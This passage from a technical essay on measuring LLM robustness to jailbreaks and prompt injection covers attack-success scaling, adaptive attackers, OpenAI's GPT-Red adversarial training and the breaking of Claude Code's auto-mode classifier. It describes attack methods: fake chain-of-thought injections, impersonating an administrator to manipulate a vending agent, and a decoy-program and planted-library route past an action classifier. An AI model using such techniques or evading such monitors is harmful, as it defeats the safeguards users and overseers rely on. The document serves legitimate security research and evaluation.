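with different constants a and b for each model. A curve through the two Sonnet figures has a b of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many attempts roughly halves −ln(ASR). The curve gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict success at 10,000. For text, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

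When most cases are broken, −ln(ASR) is close to the share still unbroken, so it is surprising that it follows a power law. For any single case, the chance of remaining unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially, which is far faster than a power law. If p is 10%, it falls from 35% after 10 attempts to 0.003% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which confirmed that individual cases follow the exponential curve and showed that averaging over cases of very unequal difficulty produces the power law. After k attempts, the attacker has probably broken any case whose p is well above 1/k and few of those whose p is well below it. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many cases have a very small p.

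To derive the law, suppose that near zero the density of cases with success chance p is C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The average unbroken share for large k is then

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. This is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the reverse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this pile-up of very hard cases. The simplest example has p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average unbroken share is then exactly 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of cases unbroken and 99 attempts leave 1%.

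An exception in the original data fits this explanation. Against Meta's Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than a power law. Within its budget, the attack succeeded on every request, so there were no extremely hard ones to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Researchers disagree about how well the power law holds at larger budgets. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that Best-of-N success doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success starts rising exponentially at very large N, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. That is plausible, because any finite set has a hardest case, and once only a few cases remain unbroken, their individual exponential curves determine the average. Either way, a forecast far beyond the tested budget depends on the hardest cases, which testers know least about. If 1,000 attempts at a request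 have all failed, its p could be 1 in 2,000 or zero.

More attempts also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 as a successful attack barely affects ASR@1, but over 1,000 attempts it would mark as broken 63% of the cases in which the model refused every time. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

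Best-of-N generates each attempt independently of earlier ones. An attacker that uses the target's replies to choose its next attempt can succeed more often, and the formula may then underestimate its success rather than overestimate it.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with 21 scenarios, such as getting a reviewing agent to accept a paper that should be rejected. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target. The attacker had up to 15 rounds per contest, and only the attacker remembered earlier rounds. Every combination of attacker, target and scenario ran five times, for a total of 945 contests.

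| Target | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Across all three targets, the success rate rose from 0.3% after one round to 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen, and it was still rising when the contests ended. If every round had been as likely to succeed as the first, the rate after fifteen rounds would have been only about 5%. That estimate is rough because the first round produced just three successes, but a separate experiment also suggests that earlier attempts help later ones. With 15 attempts per contest on three scenarios, an attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none when it couldn't.

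The target's memory also affects the score. In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of 54 contests when each attempt began a new session, but 31.5% when the target kept the earlier rounds in memory. An attacker who can start a new conversation after every failure therefore has an advantage that a count of attempts doesn't capture.

These figures also depend on the judge. Under a broader rule that searched each full reply for forbidden content, the success rate against Opus 4.6 nearly doubled to 15.2%, while the rate against GPT-5.4 rose only to 10.8%, reversing the models' order. The comparison between one round and fifteen is more reliable than the ranking of the models.

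### What access adds

More access mainly gives an attacker better feedback. Suppose a change to a prompt raises the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both times and learn nothing. An attacker who sees the model's output probabilities can tell that the change made a harmful reply 100 times as likely and build on it. With the weights, the attacker can also compute which changes are worth trying.

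In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used output probabilities in this way on models that are now several generations old. Their program added a string of 25 tokens to a written prompt, changed a few tokens at random, and kept the change if it made the target more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, the written prompt alone succeeded on none of 50 harmful requests. The random search raised this to 50%, and starting the search from strings that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100%. GCG, which needs the weights, had reached 54% in an earlier test of the same model, so a good method can more than make up for less access.

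Attackers with only text access also reached a 100% success rate against several Claude models. Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and a model tends to continue a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. A threat model that specifies text-only access should therefore also state whether users can set the system prompt or start the reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on nearly every model using whatever method its interface allowed, so their results can't show how much each kind of access helps attackers.

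Removing a feature that attacks rely on can raise a model's score without making the model more robust. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on a setting that affected the reported output probabilities, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed how that setting worked. Knowledge of the defence is another kind of access, and it raised the success rate of the search attack on MELON by about 19 percentage points.

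Attacks succeed much less often when transferred to another model than when used on the model they were developed against. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attacks against all three models. The replays worked 67.2% of the time on the original target and 11.8% of the time on the other models. Transfer also varied greatly with direction. Of the replays of attacks developed on GPT-5.4, 26 of 36 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 6 of 114 replays of attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4. Practising on a harder target may produce attacks that transfer better, but this conclusion is tentative because there were only 12 successful series against GPT-5.4.

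### Giving the target more time to reason

The model under attack can use more computing power too. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and their operators can give them longer to do this. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks, without training them on those attacks.

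Many of the tests had one clearly right answer. In one, the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. The researchers varied how long the model reasoned and gave the attacker longer prompts, more queries or more optimisation steps. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests, where the rules are vaguer. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning doesn't settle what an unclear rule means. In some tests, a little extra reasoning initially made attacks more successful, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Zaremba and colleagues also tried an attack meant to make the model reason less, so an operator who relies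 on reasoning time has to make sure attackers can't shorten it.

Later tests supported the finding that longer reasoning makes models more robust, but also found limits to it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open-weight models. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, because it gave attackers more material to exploit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the training data. Extra reasoning therefore seems to build on robustness from training and can't easily replace it.

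Anthropic's results with extended thinking on and off are just as mixed. For Claude Opus 4.8, thinking cut the share of coding attacks that succeeded from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in browser tests without safeguards the share was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). For Opus 5 in coding, thinking made little difference (0.56% with it and 0.41% without). Buyers therefore can't assume that the reasoning version of a model is safer. These tests only switched thinking on or off, so they don't show what happens as a model thinks for longer.

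### Would real attackers get that many attempts?

Each extra attempt makes a real attacker more likely to be detected, so one who keeps failing may be noticed before the 200th. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests, which let the attacker practise on the exact scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking.

A public challenge in 2026 gives the objection some support. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. But participants made only three attempts each on average, so most had little chance to learn from their failures.

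Simple arithmetic shows how much detection can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failure leads to a ban with chance d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is

p / (p + d − pd).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. If each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker succeeds before being banned 9% of the time. Lowering the chance of a ban to 1% raises the attacker's chance of success to 50%. Bans also help less when attackers can open new accounts. With ten accounts and a 10% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 62%.

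Detection is weaker still against prompt injection, because attackers can spread their attempts over many victims. One instruction planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held for a page that 10,000 such agents read, about 20 would follow the instruction. Each user would see only one attempt, though the company that runs the model might spot the pattern across its users.

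Bans also can't stop attackers from practicing on a private copy of the model, and many attacks need few attempts. Of the requests that Best-of-N broke within 10,000 attempts on Claude and GPT models, it broke more than half within the first 100. On GPT-4o, those 100 attempts cost $9 and broke about half of all the requests. Adding a prompt full of examples of compliance to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

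The objection is therefore a good reason to report attack success at small budgets as well as large ones, but it does little to justify stopping the test after a few attempts. An operator who relies on bans can test them by running the real monitoring during the evaluation and ending an attacker's session whenever the monitoring would end it in deployment.

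## Does training a model on new attacks stop its score from falling?

In most of the tests so far, the target stayed the same while the attacker gained ability, attempts or access. In practice, developers collect attacks that worked and train the next model to resist them. This adversarial training, the method that held up best for image classifiers, can cut one attacker's success rate almost to zero, but attackers unlike those in the training usually succeed more often.

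### Fixed collections and attackers that keep learning

The simplest method uses a fixed collection of attacks, D. The developer looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of L(θ, a) over all attacks a in D,

where the loss L is high when an attack works. Attacks outside D don't affect the result. Once the model resists everything in D, the loss is near zero and training has little left to correct, however many other weaknesses the model has.

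The model may also learn less than the size of D suggests. Suppose D contains 10,000 prompt injections, and 9,000 of them claim that the user's task is already finished. A model that learns to ignore this claim resists 90% of D but has learned nothing about other ways to mislead an agent.

Alternatively, the attacker can be a model that also keeps learning. When the target learns to ignore the claim about the finished task, that trick stops earning rewards, and the attacker has to find another. A frozen attacker model falls between these two methods. It can write new attacks for each version of the target, but it doesn't improve.

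*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared a learning attacker with two frozen ones, one of which could try out its attacks on the target first. The researchers trained a target against each. The target that faced the learning attacker improved fastest on tests it hadn't trained on and ended up the most robust.

Experiments with the board game Go show that even repeated training against new attackers may not be enough. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The attacker played Go badly in general, but it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo detected too late.

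*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-made positions that contained the trick. Another alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. Go should have been a favourable case, since its rules never change and the programs already learn by playing against an opponent.

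### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI built to find prompt injections and uses only internally. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with about as much computing power as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety training run.

In each training round, the software picks a task, a defender model and a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, such as making an agent post a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red may edit only one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result, an email or an unprotected file. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it based on the response and then submits a final version. Automatic checks give GPT-Red no reward if it changed something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward if the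 attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so no single trick worked on all of them. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that GPT-Red had found for one model often failed on others, a sign that it was targeting each model's weaknesses. They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It did well against that defender but worse against models it hadn't trained against.

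The attacks became more elaborate as training went on. At first, GPT-Red told the target to ignore its instructions. Later, it planted text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. OpenAI calls this a fake chain of thought.

### What GPT-Red could break

OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the GPT-Red system with people on scenarios from the public hijacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

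Part of that lead comes from letting the attacker test its attempts. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote one attack without querying the target. It did much better once it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its success against GPT-5.5 is less surprising than its success in new scenarios, because it had trained against that model. Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, was a better test of how well its skills transfer. GPT-Red developed its attack in a simulation and then used it on the real agent. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order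 a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-5.6 was thus trained against a fixed attacker, although that attacker had been trained against changing defenders. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way since about GPT-5.2.

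In the best-known result, Sol, the most capable of the three models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. OpenAI uses "direct prompt injections" to mean messages in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a PIN it must keep secret. Robustness to a collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

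Indirect injections, which are planted in material that an agent reads, worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a 3.77% success rate against Sol. These rates are the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so they can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios.

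Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks it hadn't seen in training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, and all the tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on these tests, and 89% in the best case. That is a gain on deliberately hard tests, but up to nearly half of the attacks still worked, even though they came from the same attacker that the model had trained on.

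### The same model against people's attacks

Sol's results were different against attacks written by people. Anthropic tested it on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, a set of 1,130 indirect injections from a contest, selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives later results for both kinds of attacker. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was also trained against an automated attacker, using a continuation of the GPT-Red method. The table combines the results as attack success rates.

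| Attack | How success is counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Per query | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| People, 1,130 indirect attacks | One attempt | 3.1% | – |
| People, the same attacks | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% | – |
| People, 1,810 indirect attacks | Within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The 0.05% and 20.0% rates are compatible because they cover different kinds of attack and different scenarios. The first is for direct injections, and the second is for indirect ones, which have to fool an agent in the middle of a task. GPT-Red's rate counts every query, including early drafts, while the attacks written by people had already succeeded against other models. An attacker is also more likely to succeed in fifteen attempts than in one.

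The two closest figures, 3.77% and 3.1%, are both for single attempts at indirect injection. Their similarity may be a coincidence, because one averages attempts made while the attacker was still searching and the other averages attacks selected because they had already worked.

Comparisons within each test are more useful. The 1,130 human attacks had a success rate within 15 attempts of 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners, so the similar rates don't show that such training is useless. But moving from the forerunners to the finished GPT-Red seems to have added very little protection against these human attacks, while OpenAI reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct-injection test over about four months.

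The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also depends on the attacker. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest model. Within 15 attempts, people's attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The small differences in the GPT-Red test may be due to chance, but a customer who saw only those results would not know that Luna was by far the most vulnerable to people's attacks.

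The age of the human attacks also matters. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from the 2025 contest, none worked on GPT-5.6 after one grading mistake was corrected, but the newer attacks did. Sol's rate was higher still, at 27.0%, on the set of 1,810, which added attacks from April 2026, though the selection method may also have contributed. That figure comes from OpenAI itself, so rivalry between the two companies is unlikely to explain Sol's poor result in Anthropic's test.

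### Can a larger collection produce a weaker defence?

Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger collection of injections were easier to hijack. The finding came from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train an attacker model with reinforcement learning. They ran each tool against two small open-weight models on 560 agent tasks and kept every attack that worked.

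PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 4,282. He and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's successful attacks. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. They trained others to imitate what the original model did when no attack was present.

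The researchers tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks it hadn't been trained on, two of which revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best. The last column is for a third tool, PIPETTE, which He and colleagues built.

| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
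| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of four cases, but the evidence is thin. Out of 40 tasks, the two defences differed by eight in the first row, one in the second (in PISmith's favour), one in the third and two in the fourth. Only the first difference is large, and even that could plausibly be due to chance. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, with 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of a larger collection.

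The 40 tasks were a hard sample, because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the original Qwen3-4B. "Easier to hijack" means easier than a model trained on the smaller collection, so the result doesn't mean that training left the model worse off than no training.

PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, and they gave the best defence in every row, so a large collection does no harm in itself. He and colleagues think variety makes the difference, and that the older tools kept rewording a few tricks. Both older tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by how predictable the text is. RL-Hammer's designers had found that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

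PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack misleads the agent, and the software boils these descriptions down to a list of basic strategies. A grader then scores how fully the list explains a new attack, from 0 to 1. Call that score E. A successful attack earns an extra reward of

1 − E,

and a failed one earns nothing extra. If known strategies almost fully explain an attack, so that E is 0.9, the extra reward is only 0.1. An unfamiliar one with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. PIPETTE regularly updates the list, so a new trick soon loses its value.

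The same score supports lack of variety as an explanation. He et al. used it to measure how well each tool's growing collection explained attacks from an outside source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith stopped improving after its first stages, while PIPETTE reached about 0.60. But nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and He et al. accept that lack of variety may not be the only cause.

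A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful. Imitation training on the older tools' attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to about 16%, so some injections may have failed because the agent stopped early. With the full PIPETTE method, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks. This method trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it scores individual words of the agent's output as well as the final result.

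### Can defenders keep up?

Wallace and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to improve together, because a more robust model forces the next attacker to find harder attacks, which then make better training material. There is good evidence that such gains carry over to other attackers. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of people's attacks fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, without anyone having to add those attacks to a fixed training set. However, Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so training may not explain the whole drop. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

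Training on a stored collection of attacks can also work if the attacks are strong enough. *SecPO* (2026) describes a model trained on injections that an automated attacker had refined, choosing the best of 240 attempts. A more sophisticated attack that the model hadn't seen, with 800 attempts per task, broke 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for MetaSecAlign, which had already failed against Nasr and colleagues' search. SecPO's designers ran these tests themselves, and the history of such tests is a reason to wait for independent results.

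GPT-6 Astra, PIPETTE and SecPO all resisted some attacks that were new to them, so a defence can hold against more than the kinds of attackers it met in training. But the protection shrinks as the attacker becomes less familiar. Between Sol and Astra, the success rate fell about 18-fold for GPT-Red's indirect injections but about threefold for people's attacks. A developer who tests only with the attacker used in training will therefore probably overestimate the improvement.

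Improving the attacker and defender together could also stall. He et al. trained each of them only once. They suspect that a second round might not work, because a new attacker would have too few successes against the hardened agent to learn from. But a single round can't reveal weaknesses that the training introduces. Their adaptive tests also used a small attacker model, with 4 billion parameters, against targets of up to 27 billion. It succeeded on at most 10% of tasks, but a stronger attacker might succeed on more.

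The outcome also depends on how much computing power each side uses. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defense on text-classification tasks, using open-weight models of many sizes. Giving the attack more computing power steadily raised its success rate, even against models with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer training examples to become robust, but more computing power overall. For every model tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The trend across model sizes suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models. That forecast extends results from classifiers well beyond the sizes tested, and it assumes that attackers keep using the same methods.

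## What can an evaluation certify when every attack fails?

A robustness score against one attacker is only an upper limit on worst-case robustness. When every attack fails, that limit is 100%, which is consistent with any level of worst-case robustness, so the result doesn't show that the system is safe. Concluding that real attacks will also fail requires a further assumption about the real attackers.

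### When failed attacks are evidence of safety

Treating failed attacks as evidence of robustness assumes that if a real attacker could break the target, the tester's attacker would have done so too. This is reasonable only if the tester's attacker had at least as much knowledge, access, budget and capability as the real one.

A shortfall in the test attacker's knowledge, access, budget or capability can invalidate the inference that a defence is robust. The search attack on MELON did better once the attacker model had information about how the defence worked, so a test without that information understates the risk from anyone who has read the MELON paper. An attacker who can query the target can find out why an attempt failed and fix it, which isn't possible when replaying attacks from another model. A tester with a small budget will overrate a defence that breaks only under a long attack.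 A weaker attacker model may miss attacks that a stronger one would try.

Meeting all four conditions still doesn't prove robustness, because a strong attacker can miss something that a weaker one finds. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, for instance, the crowd outdid the automated search.

The conditions can also stop holding after the test. Suppose a company tests its agent in March, using the best attacker model anyone can rent. It explains the defence to the model and allows it more attempts than a criminal could afford. Every attack fails. In June, another developer releases a better model. The agent hasn't changed and the March records are still accurate, but outsiders can now rent a more capable attacker than the one the company used.

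The release of a more capable model means the evaluation's assumption about attacker capability no longer holds. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, a large enough increase in capability can double the attack success rate. The assumption about attacker budget may also no longer hold if the new model is cheaper or needs fewer attempts. The release doesn't by itself change what outsiders know about the defence or what access they have.

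A developer can test with an attacker that outsiders can't access, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, but this only postpones the problem until public models catch up.

### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer and used to ask permission for many of them. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would soon start in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other detectors look for planted instructions in the material the agent reads.

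Anthropic had a good reason for the change, because users were approving 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. In one study, 1,053 paid testers rejected a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside a test, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and two other Claude models did equally well.

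The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with its comparable review mode on, and 19.03% of the time with it off. These results serve as a control, showing that the attacks could break a leading agent and that Claude's clean record wasn't simply due to weak attacks.

The test provides much less evidence about auto mode itself, because almost none of the attacks would have succeeded without the classifier. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 runs.

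The same article reports two other tests that gave the classifier more to do. In the study with paid testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. It also missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into records of coding sessions. That fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

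Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had sounded more confident elsewhere, telling an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as Willison reported.

### How Rehberger got through

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He wanted to see how the zero result would hold up against a targeted attack.

In Rehberger's tests, the user only asks Claude to summarise a web page. The site leads Claude to download an archive containing encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude sensibly refuses to run a stranger's program and writes its own decoder. Rehberger expected this refusal and included the program as a decoy. Claude then runs its decoder inside the downloaded folder, where a planted file takes the place of a standard component that the decoder needs. Loading that file runs the attacker's code.

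*0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports five runs of each of three versions of an attack, which succeeded three, three and four times. The 80% in the headlines is the four successes in five runs of the best version. Pooling the versions gives 10 successes in 15 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%, but even the low end is far above zero.

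The classifier missed the attack partly because it receives the agent's proposed commands but not their results, a restriction that keeps planted text from reaching it (veganmosfet, 2026, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*). The commands here were a download and a short decoding script, both ordinary for a coding agent to run. The harmful code was in a file that the classifier never read. In several runs, Claude detected afterwards that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

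Other attackers succeeded with different methods. Two weeks earlier, veganmosfet had hidden instructions in an image in a code repository, and the agent ran code from a remote server in 6 of 10 trials. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes injections scattered through a software library's source code. These injections hijacked both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its review mode when a user asked them to check the library for security problems, though the brief lists mostly older models.

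The commissioned test never met the conditions for inferring safety, regardless of whether a new model came out. Its attackers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. Attacks transferred from one model to another often lose most of their effectiveness, as Jain and colleagues' replayed attacks did. Rehberger attacked the actual product and built his attack around how it behaved, so he had better access and knew more about his target than the test's attackers did.

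Cornelißen writes that Anthropic closed his report as "Informative" on the grounds that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation plus control of network traffic. Rehberger similarly advises users to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it. The disagreement is mostly about what a reader was entitled to conclude from a chart showing 0.00%.

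### What 720 failures can rule out

Statistics gives a partial answer. If each of n independent runs succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a record with no successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

For 720 runs the limit is 3/720, or 0.42%. But this treats ten runs of one scenario as ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that 4% of the scenarios Trajectory Labs might have written always work on Claude and the rest never do. A random selection of 72 would miss every working one about 5% of the time, and running each scenario more times wouldn't change that. If only the scenarios count as independent, n is 72 and the limit is about 4%.

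The truth lies somewhere between, depending on how alike the runs of one scenario are. If ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1, the 720 runs are worth about

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. A ρ of 0.5 gives 131, and a limit of 2.3%. Other tests suggest using the cautious end of the range. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on computer use, every success came from a single scenario.

These limits still allow for many successful attacks, even though the measured rate is 0.00%. If 10,000 agents each met one attack of this sort, a rate of 0.42% would mean 42 hijacked agents, and a rate of 4% would mean 400. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent scenarios without a successful attack.

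But more scenarios of the same sort wouldn't have helped with Rehberger's attack. Both limits depend on future attacks resembling random draws from the same source as the 72, which is the set of prompt injections that one company would write and tune on Opus 4.7. Rehberger's attack may not be a prompt injection. Willison accepted a reader's point that Claude never follows a malicious instruction from the website during the attack, and suggested calling it a "confused environment attack".

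Real attackers don't choose attacks at random. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, nine of which never work and one of which works 80% of the time. Testing only the nine gives a success rate of zero, and sampling all ten equally gives 8%. But an attacker who has found the tenth kind will use only that one and succeed 80% of the time. A confidence limit computed from the other nine doesn't bound that attacker's success rate.

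### Randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a guarantee that holds however skilled the attacker is, provided the attack stays within stated limits. For image classifiers, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, labels them all with an ordinary network, and answers with the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a simple, proven formula for the guarantee.

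An attacker can alter the picture before the noise goes on. But if the alteration is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like noisy copies of the original, and this limits how many votes can change. Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and r the Euclidean length of the alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After any alteration of length r, the winning label keeps at least this share of the votes:

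Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The label is certain to win as long as its share stays above one half, which means for every r smaller than the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

(If the runner-up's share q is also known, the radius is σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)], which can be larger. The simpler version assumes that the runner-up has all the remaining votes.)

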